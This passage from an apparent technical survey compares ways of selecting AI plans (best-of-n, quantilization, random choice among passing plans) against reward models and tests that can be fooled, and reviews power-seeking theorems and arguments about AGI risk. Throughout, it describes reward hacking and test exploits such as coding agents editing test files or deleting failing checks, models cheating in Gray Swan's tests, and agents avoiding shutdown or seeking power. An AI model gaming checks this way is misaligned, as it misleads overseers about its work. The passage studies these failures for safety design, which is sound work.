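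The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted nearly as well as √(ln M), explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%, and each fit used only ten reward models. With either formula, collecting more comparisons raises the best achievable result, but with rapidly diminishing returns.

### How often real reward models fail at the top

A gold model's scores define quality, so researchers can't use them to measure how often best-of-n returns wrong answers. They need tasks with checkable answers to measure that.

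Gui and colleagues used a public collection of 32 responses per prompt across five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs from MBPP+. They scored the responses with 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they checked whether the four highest-scoring responses were correct more often than the average response.

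In 59 combinations they were. The six failures were all on MBPP+, where nearly half of the reward models failed.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best number of candidates | Loss of accuracy from there to 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
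| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Four of the models did harm from the second candidate on.

Random guessing would give a rank accuracy of 50%, so the six reward models scored correct programs above incorrect ones barely more often than chance, or less often. Most of these failures therefore reflect poor ranking overall rather than a flaw confined to the highest-scoring responses. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted which combinations would fail about as well as the check on the top four responses did. A measure of how spread out the highest scores were, which used no information about correctness, did not predict the failures.

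The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to describe what the function does, but less likely to include examples or assertions that would test the code. Eurus's top-scoring programs were correct more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. A reward model that is safe to use with one model's outputs may therefore fail with another's.

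For mathematics, Gui and colleagues extended the search to 256 candidates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 500 competition problems and 1,319 school problems, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, as is usual, none of the eight curves showed a statistically clear decline. The largest estimated drop was 0.7 points.

Changing the input produced a decline. Tulu 3 8B received the answers to the competition problems without the questions, presented as if a user had written them. Accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6 points at 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when a placeholder replaced the question and the format stayed the same as usual, so the unfamiliar format was probably part of the cause. A mistake in how a system presents plans to its reward model could have a similar effect.

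Yano and colleagues used a much larger sample, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or competitive programming problem with an answering model. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of all cases, correct answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the larger spread, which is the condition for an eventual collapse if scores are Gaussian.

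Yet average accuracy kept rising. The table gives their results for four reward models, on all problems and on the subset where they found a decline.

| Reward model | All problems, 32 candidates | All problems, 8,192 | Declining problems, 32 | Declining problems, 512 | Declining problems, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
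| Skywork-Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B (Allen Institute for AI) | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 17.4% | 5.7% |

The crossing point n* helps explain why a collapse that is common in theory rarely shows up in the averages. Based on the average scores that Yano and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, n* is about 125 for one model's answers to school problems and in the tens of thousands for the same model's answers to competition problems. For a weaker model's answers to the competition problems, the two spreads are so similar that n* is too large to matter. Individual problems differ from these averages, and many of the real score distributions have shorter upper tails than a Gaussian, which could delay the collapse further.

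The steep falls in the last column also call for some caution. Researchers who pick out the problems where accuracy declines will necessarily find a decline. And if a system draws 8,192 times from a pool of 10,000 answers, the candidates include the pool's highest-scoring answer more than half the time, so the result for each problem depends heavily on whether that one answer is correct.

For a few dozen to a few hundred candidates, then, a decline in average accuracy is uncommon as long as the reward model can judge the task at all. It was absent from mathematics with up to 256 candidates, and at 32 candidates it was confined to code, where several reward models were close to guessing. (Repairs for the cases that do decline are in "Selection rules that discount the highest scores".)

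A rising average is much weaker evidence about exploits. In the running example, best-of-32 returns an exploit in 3.2% of runs, about 32 times the base rate. Choosing among 32 answers with an otherwise good reward model would easily improve accuracy by more than 3.2 percentage points, so the average would still rise. The candidates in these experiments were also ordinary answers to questions, written by models that had no access to the test. A coding agent that can edit the test files, or store the expected outputs in its program, can produce top-scoring plans of a kind these pools did not contain.

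## Quantilization: drawing at random from the top fraction

Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring candidate, so it returns a rare plan with an inflated score whenever it samples one. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, uses the score only to decide which plans are eligible. A q-quantilizer sorts the plans in the base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, draws from the top 10%. If q is 1, this is a single draw from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches always returning the highest-scoring plan.

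MIRI illustrates the purpose of quantilization with an AI system whose task is to make money on the stock market. A system that maximizes profit might crash the market if that is the most profitable option. If the base distribution consists of things a human trader might do, crashing the market has a very low probability, and a quantilizer can raise that probability only somewhat.

### The bound on expected harm

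A q-quantilizer returns a plan x with probability π(x) = p(x)/q if x is in the top fraction and 0 otherwise, where p(x) is the plan's probability in the base distribution. A plan that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. No plan is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

Let c(x) be the harm that plan x does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

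Σ π(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x)/q)c(x) = (1/q) Σ p(x)c(x).

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a single draw from the base distribution, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why. If the base distribution's plans do $5 of damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer's plans do at most $50 on average, and they reach this limit only if every harmful plan is in the top tenth.

Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under this bound. If a rule must keep its expected harm within 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible c, it can't return any plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, because all the harm might lie in that one plan. A q-quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit because it gives the top-scoring plan as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next plan,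 and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The bound also gives a way to choose q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true value as the score plus a part the score leaves out. If that part is never positive and averages at least −k over the base distribution, a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least the average score of the top fraction minus k/q. Lowering q raises the average score but also raises the possible loss, k/q. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is 0.005, the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q, which peaks at 0.90 when q = 0.1. It is only 0.495 for a 0.01-quantilizer or for a single draw from the base distribution (q = 1).

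In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar result for an agent that can settle in any state. Some states are corrupt, meaning they display a high reward but may be worth nothing. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose displayed reward is above a threshold. If high rewards are at least as common as they would be under an even spread, and 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most 0.06 of the reward on average. An agent that always picks the state with the highest displayed reward can lose nearly all the reward, because that state may be corrupt.

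### Building a quantilizer by rejection sampling

The easiest way to build a quantilizer is to draw plans from the base distribution until one scores above the threshold for the top fraction q. This procedure, called rejection sampling, is first-acceptable search with independent draws and no attempt cap, so passing plans keep their relative probabilities from the base distribution. It needs 1/q draws on average. A coding assistant that samples independent patches until one passes the tests is therefore a quantilizer.

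The correspondence is exact only if a fraction q of the base distribution passes the threshold. Designers can estimate the right threshold from a pilot sample. For q = 10%, if they draw 1,000 plans and use the score of the 100th best, the true fraction above it will usually be between 8% and 12%. If many plans tie at the threshold, as when a test gives only a pass or a fail, the system has to accept tied plans with a probability below 1 to hit q exactly.

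With a fixed threshold, q varies from task to task. In the mix of tasks from "Stopping at the first acceptable plan", 10% of proposals pass on easy tasks and 0.2% on hard ones, so the same search is a 0.1-quantilizer on the easy tasks and a 0.002-quantilizer on the hard ones. On the hard tasks, it can make a plan 500 times as likely, and half of the plans it returns are exploits. A true 0.1-quantilizer would return an exploit on 1% of the hard tasks, but it would return a plan that fails the test on 98% of them, because almost all the plans in its top tenth fail.

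Capping the number of attempts gives the same protection as quantilization without returning plans that fail. As with best-of-n, a search that makes at most N draws can't return any plan more than N times as often as the base distribution does. With a cap of ten, the search returns an exploit on about 1% of the hard tasks and nothing on 98%. Half of the plans it returns for hard tasks are exploits, because neither the cap nor the quantilizer can distinguish exploits from honest plans that pass.

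### Quantilization and best-of-n compared

For a fair comparison with best-of-n, both rules should put equal pressure on the score. One measure of pressure is the average score rank of the returned plan, which is also its chance of outscoring a fresh draw. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) calls this chance the win rate, and notes that a high win rate doesn't imply good results if the score is wrong. The average rank is 1 − q/2 for a q-quantilizer and n/(n+1) for best-of-n. They are equal when

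q = 2/(n+1).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore corresponds to best-of-19. The table also includes best-of-10, which has the same largest density ratio as the quantilizer. The chances of returning honest plans and exploits come from the running example, in which every exploit outscores every honest plan.

| | 0.1-quantilizer | Best-of-19 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score rank | 95% | 95% | 91% |
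| Largest density ratio | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Average number of draws | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Returns an honest plan | 99.0% | 84.6% | 64.1% |
| Returns an exploit | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.30 | 2.00 | 1.40 |

At equal average rank, the quantilizer needs about half as many draws as best-of-n and returns about half as many exploits. When the two are matched on density ratio instead, the quantilizer returns about as many exploits but many more honest plans. Best-of-n has the practical advantage that it can make all its draws at once, whereas the quantilizer needs more than 20 draws in 12% of runs.

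As in the comparison with first-acceptable search, best-of-n does better than the quantilizer if exploits score below every honest pass. Best-of-19 would then return an exploit in only 0.3% of runs, while the quantilizer would still return one in 1%.

### Density ratio or KL divergence

Best-of-19 looks milder than the quantilizer by KL divergence, at 2.00 nats against 2.30. As n grows and the quantilizer's fraction shrinks to match, this gap approaches 0.31 nats, even though best-of-n's largest density ratio approaches twice the quantilizer's. The two measures rank the rules differently because best-of-19 draws 13.5% of its winners from below the 90th percentile, where the quantilizer draws none, and this lowers its KL divergence. In the running example, all of those winners fail the test. Best-of-19 also makes plans in the top 3.5%, where the exploits are, more than ten times as likely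 as they were before selection.

The density ratio matters more when an exploit is rare and very harmful. The expected harm is the harm the exploit does times the probability of returning it, and that probability is the density ratio times the base probability. If an exploit in the running example does fifty times as much harm as an honest plan does good, the quantilizer gains an average of 0.49 of an honest plan's value per run, while best-of-19 loses an average of 0.10.

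Even a tight KL limit can allow the average score to rise without bound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if scores under the base distribution have a heavy tail, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. It matches the base distribution almost all the time but very occasionally produces an enormous score. Suppose the base distribution gives a score above t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1, so the average score is 2. Raising the probability of a score above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 raises the average to about 22. The KL divergence is only 0.00015, but the density ratio is ten million. Under a density-ratio limit of 10, no rule could raise the average above about 6.3. If the enormous scores come from errors in the score, the rise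 from 2 to 22 adds no true value.

χ² divergence lies between these two measures. It averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), training with a χ² penalty often prevented reward hacking better than training with a KL penalty. But χ² divergence barely distinguishes the 0.1-quantilizer (9.0) from best-of-19 (8.8). Only a limit on the largest ratio bounds the harm from an exploit that could be anywhere in the ranking.

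### A safe base distribution

The protection this bound gives depends on how often the base distribution proposes exploits. If 5% of proposals are exploits, a 0.1-quantilizer may return one up to half the time. If 10% are exploits and they score highest, it always returns one. The tasks with contradictory tests in "Retrying after seeing the test's verdict" are an extreme case, because every plan that passes is a violation.

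This dependence also limits Taylor's answer to an old objection to satisficing, which is that an agent could meet almost any threshold by building a second agent that maximizes the score. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. Such delegation was rare in human behaviour in 2015, but coding agents now routinely start other agents. Delegation would therefore be common in a base distribution built from their behaviour, and the bound would do little to prevent it.

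Drawing at random can also fail when many high-scoring plans share the same flaw. If a thousand differently worded patches all delete the same failing check and only one repairs the bug, a random draw from the highest-scoring patches will almost always choose a deletion. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem for agents that choose among policies, because many policies may collect their reward from a single corrupt state. They propose grouping policies so that each group relies on different states, then choosing among the groups. They regard the method as theoretical because it requires estimating the value of every possible policy.

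They also show that not every kind of randomness helps. In their example, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state that displays a reward of 1. An agent that adds a little randomness to its choice of action ends up in the corrupt state nearly every time, because so many actions lead there. An agent that quantilizes over the two states goes to each of them half the time.

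### Repeated choices

Quantilizing each step of a long plan gives much weaker protection than quantilizing the plan as a whole. Suppose an exploit takes two steps, such as disabling a log and then deleting a file, and the base distribution takes each step independently once in 1,000 tries, so it takes both once in a million. A quantilizer that chooses whole plans with q = 0.1 takes both at most once in 100,000 tries. Applying a 0.1-quantilizer to each step can make each step ten times as likely, so the exploit can occur once in 10,000 tries. Over ten steps, this can make a plan up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

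The bound still holds if the total harm is the sum of the steps' harms and no step's harm depends on the others. Each step's expected harm then rises by at most a factor of ten, and so does the total. The bound can fail when steps that are harmless separately cause harm in combination. Quantilizing whole plans handles those cases, but the agent must then draw and score complete plans before it acts, which is difficult when the outcome of one step affects what should come next.

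### Hidden benefits

The bound assumes that the hidden part of a plan's value can be much worse than expected but not much better. Carey works out what happens without this assumption. Suppose half of the base distribution's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. These cancel out on average across the base distribution, but a 0.1-quantilizer may draw only from the harmful half and lose 100 every time.

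| Hidden part of the value | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can be very bad but not very good | Quantilization |
| Can be very good but not very bad | Maximizing the score or copying the base distribution, depending on the numbers |
| Can be very good or very bad | Copying the base distribution |

Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) treats the last row as the realistic case for a fully autonomous AI, whose actions could have enormous effects, good or bad. The post says quantilization may suit narrower tasks in which a small improvement on human performance is enough. Repairing a program is arguably such a task. A patch that passes the tests is seldom much better than it looks, but it could be much worse, for example if it deletes a customer's data.

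The same post warns against the common compromise of maximizing a weighted sum of the score and a measure of similarity to human behaviour. An agent that does this tends to settle on one action. If that action is rare in the base distribution, it may be very harmful while barely raising the base distribution's average harm, so the guarantee fails.

### Carey's experiments

To test quantilization, Carey built three games in which the agent's score differs from the designer's true objective.

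| Game | Score given to the agent | True objective | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Move forward without falling | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

For each game, Carey trained one agent to maximize the score, another to imitate all the demonstrations, and several quantilizers to imitate only the top-scoring fraction q, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. The score-maximizing agents all gamed the score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it would bounce indefinitely.

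The quantilizers had better true results than these agents in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, while the more lenient ones barely did. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, since the hidden part could only lower the value there.

A lack of data may be part of the explanation. One percent of the Hopper demonstrations is 38 attempts, but one percent of the pinball demonstrations is only about four games, which is very little for training a neural network. The networks also only approximated the demonstrations they learned from, so they could take actions that no human had taken, and the bound doesn't cover those. Rejection sampling from a language model avoids both problems because it returns the model's own outputs unchanged.

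The result still shows that being safer than a maximizer isn't enough to justify quantilization. It should also beat a single draw from the base distribution, which takes less computation and doesn't raise the chance of picking an exploit. It can do so only if higher-scoring plans are usually better within the range it selects from.

### Choosing the fraction and cutting off the top

The top fraction contains many mediocre plans if q is too large and may contain little besides exploits if q is too small. In the Student's t example from "Returning the highest-scoring of n candidates", where half of all plans are good, a 0.5-quantilizer returns a good plan 67% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer 73% and a 0.01-quantilizer 64%. Kwa and colleagues prove that under broad conditions, if independent errors have a much heavier tail than true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true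 value back down to the base average, just as adding candidates to best-of-n does. They describe drawing from above a threshold as a possible model of a satisficing agent that picks acceptable actions at random.

If the only way to score well is to do harm, the top fraction is harmful for every choice of q, and the designers need a different score.

A related design draws from all plans that score within, say, 10% of the highest possible score, however many there are. This excludes mediocre plans when good ones are rare, but very few plans may qualify. If exploits in the running example scored 100 out of 100 and honest plans at most 80, the system would return only exploits.

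If exploits collect at the very top, it seems natural to exclude the top too. In a 2023 question listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, the user Alex_Altair asked why quantilizers don't do this. In the running example, a system that drew from the top 10% but excluded the top 0.1% would never return an exploit, and its largest density ratio would rise only from 10 to 10.1.

Taylor's theorem gives no reason to exclude the highest-scoring plans, because it assumes nothing about where the harm lies. Excluding them lowers the expected score and puts more probability on the remaining plans, any of which could be the harmful ones. If exploits scored just above the threshold in the running example, removing the top 1% of plans would discard only honest ones and raise the exploit share from 1% to 1.1%. Excluding the top plans therefore makes sense only for someone who has reason to believe that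 the score gets less reliable towards the top and has a rough idea of where this begins.

Someone who knew the whole calibration curve wouldn't need to draw at random at all, since the best rule would be to return a plan from the rank where the curve is highest. In the Student's t example, this is near the 90th percentile, where 76% of plans are good. The 0.1-quantilizer already reaches 73% without this knowledge. (How to estimate such a curve and what to do with it belongs to "Selection rules that discount the highest scores".)

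### Quantilizing a language model

A language model is an obvious base distribution because it can imitate a careful person's plans and anyone can sample from it. But in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) doubts that quantilizing one is worthwhile. When q is near 1, the system is about as safe as the model and hardly more capable. When q is small, it returns plans the model would seldom write, which could include those of a more dangerous author, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. A 0.001-quantilizer needs 1,000 draws on average to gain about 10 bits of selection, and Jermyn suspects that the computation would be better used to train a larger model for longer.

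One reply under the post argues that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other ways of getting capable behaviour, provided the training data are safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. It also considers unsafe training data a bigger problem than the trade-off Jermyn describes. Another reply points out that the guarantee no longer holds if a plan's hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn agrees that useful limits may not exist.

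The case for quantilization is strongest where developers have already decided to search. Jermyn is right that quantilizing adds risk to a trusted model, but many systems already draw repeatedly and select from the results. For those systems, the relevant comparison is with another selection rule that uses the same model and budget, such as best-of-10 in the table above.

Training could reduce the number of samples needed. The first reply suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that it produces plans from the top fraction on its first try. A further comment describes a model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs, so that its ordinary plans gradually improve. If each round keeps only the top half of the previous round's distribution, the limit on the density ratio doubles every time. After ten rounds it is 1,024, the same as for a single quantilizer with q of about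 0.001. Gradual improvement can therefore leave little of the guarantee, even if no single step looks extreme.

LessWrong's description of the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design people could build seems too pessimistic about rejection sampling, which is simple and widely used. But direct tests of quantilization on language models appear to be rare. Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, reports no results. It outlines experiments in training agents to behave like quantilizers, with small language models as one possible test. The simplest version limits the reward an agent can earn, so scoring further above a threshold brings no extra benefit.

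Other recent systems use a threshold but aren't described as quantilizers. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* suggests choosing the threshold in advance from GPT-4's comparisons of responses and refining it with human feedback. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) presents SafeThink, which requires a model's reasoning to reach a threshold on a safety score. The share of safe responses rises steeply as scores approach the threshold, then stays at about 90% above it. Always picking the highest-scoring response would therefore be no safer than drawing at random from those that pass, and about one passing response in ten would still be unsafe. SafeThink also steers the model instead of only filtering its outputs, so the 1/q bound doesn't automatically apply.

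Robotics offers some evidence that choosing at random among high-scoring options can help. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws 75 candidate actions for a robot and compares always taking the highest-scoring one with a random choice that favours high scores. When errors made the dynamics "under-responsive", the random choice raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With "over-responsive" dynamics, safe completions rose from 47.8% to 52.2% and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. The gains were smaller when the errors were random noise in the robot's outputs, and the best degree of randomness depended on the type of error. The random choice in this experiment weights candidates by score, whereas a quantilizer treats all candidates in its top fraction alike, so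 the results are better evidence for random selection that favours high scores in general than for Taylor's rule.

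## Choosing at random among all acceptable plans

First-acceptable search and quantilization both favour plans that the model proposes often. A system could instead collect every plan that passes the test and pick one at random. This rule is incomplete until someone gives each plan a weight, and different weights can lead to opposite results.

### Equal weight for each distinct plan

Suppose the passing plans in the running example are three different honest plans and 300 variants of one exploit that differ only in comments and variable names. If the system weights passing plans by their base probabilities, it returns an exploit 1% of the time, as first-acceptable search does. If it weights each distinct plan equally, it returns an exploit 300 times in 303, or 99% of the time. Equal weighting makes each variant 990 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, compared with ten times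 for first-acceptable search.

Designers can give plans equal weights by accident. This can happen when a system draws a fixed number of candidates, deletes exact duplicates and then picks one of the remaining passing plans at random. If the 300 variants are equally common, the exploit share then depends on how many candidates the system draws.

| Candidates drawn | Exploit share, duplicates kept | Exploit share, duplicates deleted |
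|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 97% |

The search finds the three honest plans early, and finding them again doesn't enlarge the pool. It keeps finding new variants of the exploit for much longer.

For programs, equal weighting may not be possible. Anyone can add comments to a program without end, so there are infinitely many acceptable programs, and no rule can give them all the same positive probability. A length limit solves this but favours short code, which leaves more room for comments. In the example from "How the order of the search decides the result", the exploit "b" is seven characters shorter than the correct answer "max(a,b)", so under any length limit it leaves room for seven more characters of comment. If each of these could be any of 50 characters, "b" would have about 780 billion times as many variants as "max(a,b)".

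### Who decides which plans are equivalent

The obvious repair is to group equivalent plans and give each group the same weight. The result then depends on the groups.

| Weights | Chance of returning an exploit |
|---|---|
| Base probabilities | 1% |
| Equal for each distinct plan | 99% |
| Equal for each group, with the exploit's variants merged | 25% |
| Equal for each group, with the three honest plans merged too | 50% |

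The acceptance test can't determine which grouping is right. If it checks a program's outputs, all passing programs give the same outputs on the tested inputs, so they are equivalent by that standard. The two SymPy patches in the first section were equivalent in this sense, though only one was correct. Someone has to choose which extra inputs or side effects to compare. Comparing the programs' text instead doesn't work, because two patches can differ by one character and behave very differently.

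Base probabilities avoid this problem, because a group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, however finely someone divides it. But they also favor whatever the model proposes most often. If the model proposed the exploit nine times as often as all the honest passes together, sampling by base probability would return it 90% of the time, while the third rule in the table would still return it 25% of the time. Grouping therefore helps when a model keeps proposing the same bad plan, and does harm when bad plans are rare.

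### Retargetability

A result about AI systems that choose between small and large sets of outcomes also relies on counting distinct outcomes. Turner and others first proved it for agents that maximize a reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to many other ways of choosing, including satisficing.

Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a system brings about an outcome in the set X. Here θ is an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A permutation φ reshuffles those numbers among the outcomes, for example by swapping two of them. The system is retargetable from a set A to a set B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

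if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

The same reshuffle turns every goal that favours A into one that favours B. It never turns two different goals into the same one, so each goal that favours A has its own partner that favours B. Among all the reshuffled versions of any goal, at least as many therefore favour B as favour A. If n different reshuffles do this and no two of them ever produce the same goal, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A.

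Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, which is the only outcome in A. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple, the two outcomes in B. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, two for each row of the table below. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. The quantilizer gives the three outcomes equal weight and draws from the top half of that weight, ranked by utility, so it picks the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second-best one-third of the time.

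| Utility of being killed | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives | 0.5-quantilizer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The maximizer and the quantilizer each favour survival under four assignments and death under two. The satisficer favours survival under two and is indifferent under the other four, so it never favours death.

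The averages agree because all three rules depend only on the utilities. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their chances of being chosen, so each outcome is chosen a third of the time on average across all six assignments. The same is true of best-of-n with equally weighted draws, and even of a system that seeks the lowest utility. If the right-hand side had 500 outcomes instead of two, Pac-Man would survive 99.8% of the time on average under any of these rules. This tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side, not from how hard the system optimizes, so settling for "good enough" doesn't remove it.

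Turner and Tadepalli prove this for quantilizers only when the base distribution gives every option equal weight. Suppose instead that it proposes the left-hand outcome 98% of the time and each fruit 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer goes left at least 80% of the time under all six assignments, even when going left has the lowest utility. A quantilizer based on cautious human behaviour could resist retargeting in the same way.

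The random choice must also be between outcomes, not individual movements. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. The result applies only to a system capable enough to reach the larger set. They note that DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward for outcomes elsewhere could redirect it.

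### What the counting leaves open

The theorem concerns most reshuffled versions of a goal, but it doesn't give the probability that developers will choose one of them or that training will produce a system that pursues one. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove people will build misaligned AI that seeks power. They also list cases where the results don't apply or aren't worrying, such as a system whose goals match people's interests.

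Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to the earlier theorem. If someone would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, swapping the values they assign to those two options would make them prefer robbery. It doesn't follow that they could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the ways of reshuffling the values that favour crime, but makes the person hardly any more likely to commit a crime.

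Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone describes the options. The earlier theorem can make shutdown look unattractive because it treats shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could tame dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally and treat Dreamland like a single shutdown state, but then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

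The problem with the 300 exploit variants also arises in the Pac-Man example if four different ghosts wait on the left and each death counts as a separate outcome. A random maximizer then dies two-thirds of the time.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument with a stricter definition of "more options". One option gives an agent more power than another if it keeps available every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and adds new ones. An expected-utility maximizer with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power, and the proof doesn't depend on counting states. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option counts as giving more power. Tarsney concludes that the result may predict little about behaviour, except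 for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The result also assumes that the agent maximizes, so it doesn't directly cover a system that accepts any acceptable plan.

### Are most plans for very ambitious goals dangerous?

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger considers a plan picked at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a simulation of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger expects that carrying out such a plan would almost certainly kill everyone.

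The argument has three steps. First, a goal this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it involves gathering as many resources as possible and removing potential threats. Third, people need some of those resources to live, and they could interfere with the plan, for example by building a rival AI. On this view, the danger comes from what the task requires rather than from any ill will in the planner.

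If Bensinger is right, first-acceptable search with this base distribution would almost always return a lethal plan. Quantilizing would not help, because it only guarantees a limit on how much selection can increase the base distribution's expected harm.

One commenter doubted that knowing only that a plan succeeds is enough to make lethal plans dominate. Suppose lethal plans succeed nine times as often as harmless ones. If half of all plans are lethal, 90% of the successful ones are, but if only one plan in a thousand is lethal, fewer than 1% of the successful ones are. Length weighting matters too, because steps that eliminate threats make a plan longer. If every extra bit of length halves a plan's weight, a ninefold advantage makes up for only about three bits. For an extremely hard goal, the advantage could be vastly greater than ninefold, which is presumably what Bensinger has in mind,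 but nobody knows how large it is.

A second dispute is over which distribution AI plans come from. Bensinger argues that machine learning is on track to produce plans more like randomly sampled ones than like those of a civilization of brilliant humans, while conceding that neither is a particularly good approximation. The researcher Quintin Pope replied that training does not sample at random from all the networks that perform well. He added that any way of generating plans can be described as random sampling with some set of weights on the plans. Bensinger therefore has to show how the weights on an AI's plans differ from those on a person's, and why the difference is deadly.

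Another commenter answered that human plans reflect features of biology and culture that artificial networks will lack, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects things to go well anyway. Others replied that language models learn from human writing and so take on much of human thinking. One noted that a system can search for how a person would achieve a goal, which selects from a very different set of plans.

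For ordinary tasks, the evidence supports Pope's emphasis on the weights. In Gray Swan's tests, models given the same scenarios cheated at very different rates, so the danger didn't come from the tasks alone. It can come from the task alone in extreme cases, such as coding tasks that no agent can pass without cheating. The main disagreement is over whether superhumanly ambitious goals resemble those extreme cases, and tests on ordinary tasks can't resolve it.

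Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Bensinger's framing because it treats the worry about agents that try to achieve goals as a misconception, while Ngo considers it the core worry. But a search that returns any acceptable plan need not have goals, so it makes sense to ask about the plans themselves when choosing a selection rule.

### Choosing by explicit safety criteria

There are usually many plans that meet a modest goal. In their SatisfIA research project, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues propose picking a safe one by explicit criteria instead of at random. Heitzig doubts that unsafe ways of meeting a goal are always rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. Sampling from all complete policies also quickly becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

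Their designs give the agent an "aspiration" instead of something to maximize. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. A satisficer that must achieve at least a certain amount could still maximize, but this agent can't unless the target is the maximum.

The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected total it could get after each possible action. At each step, it then

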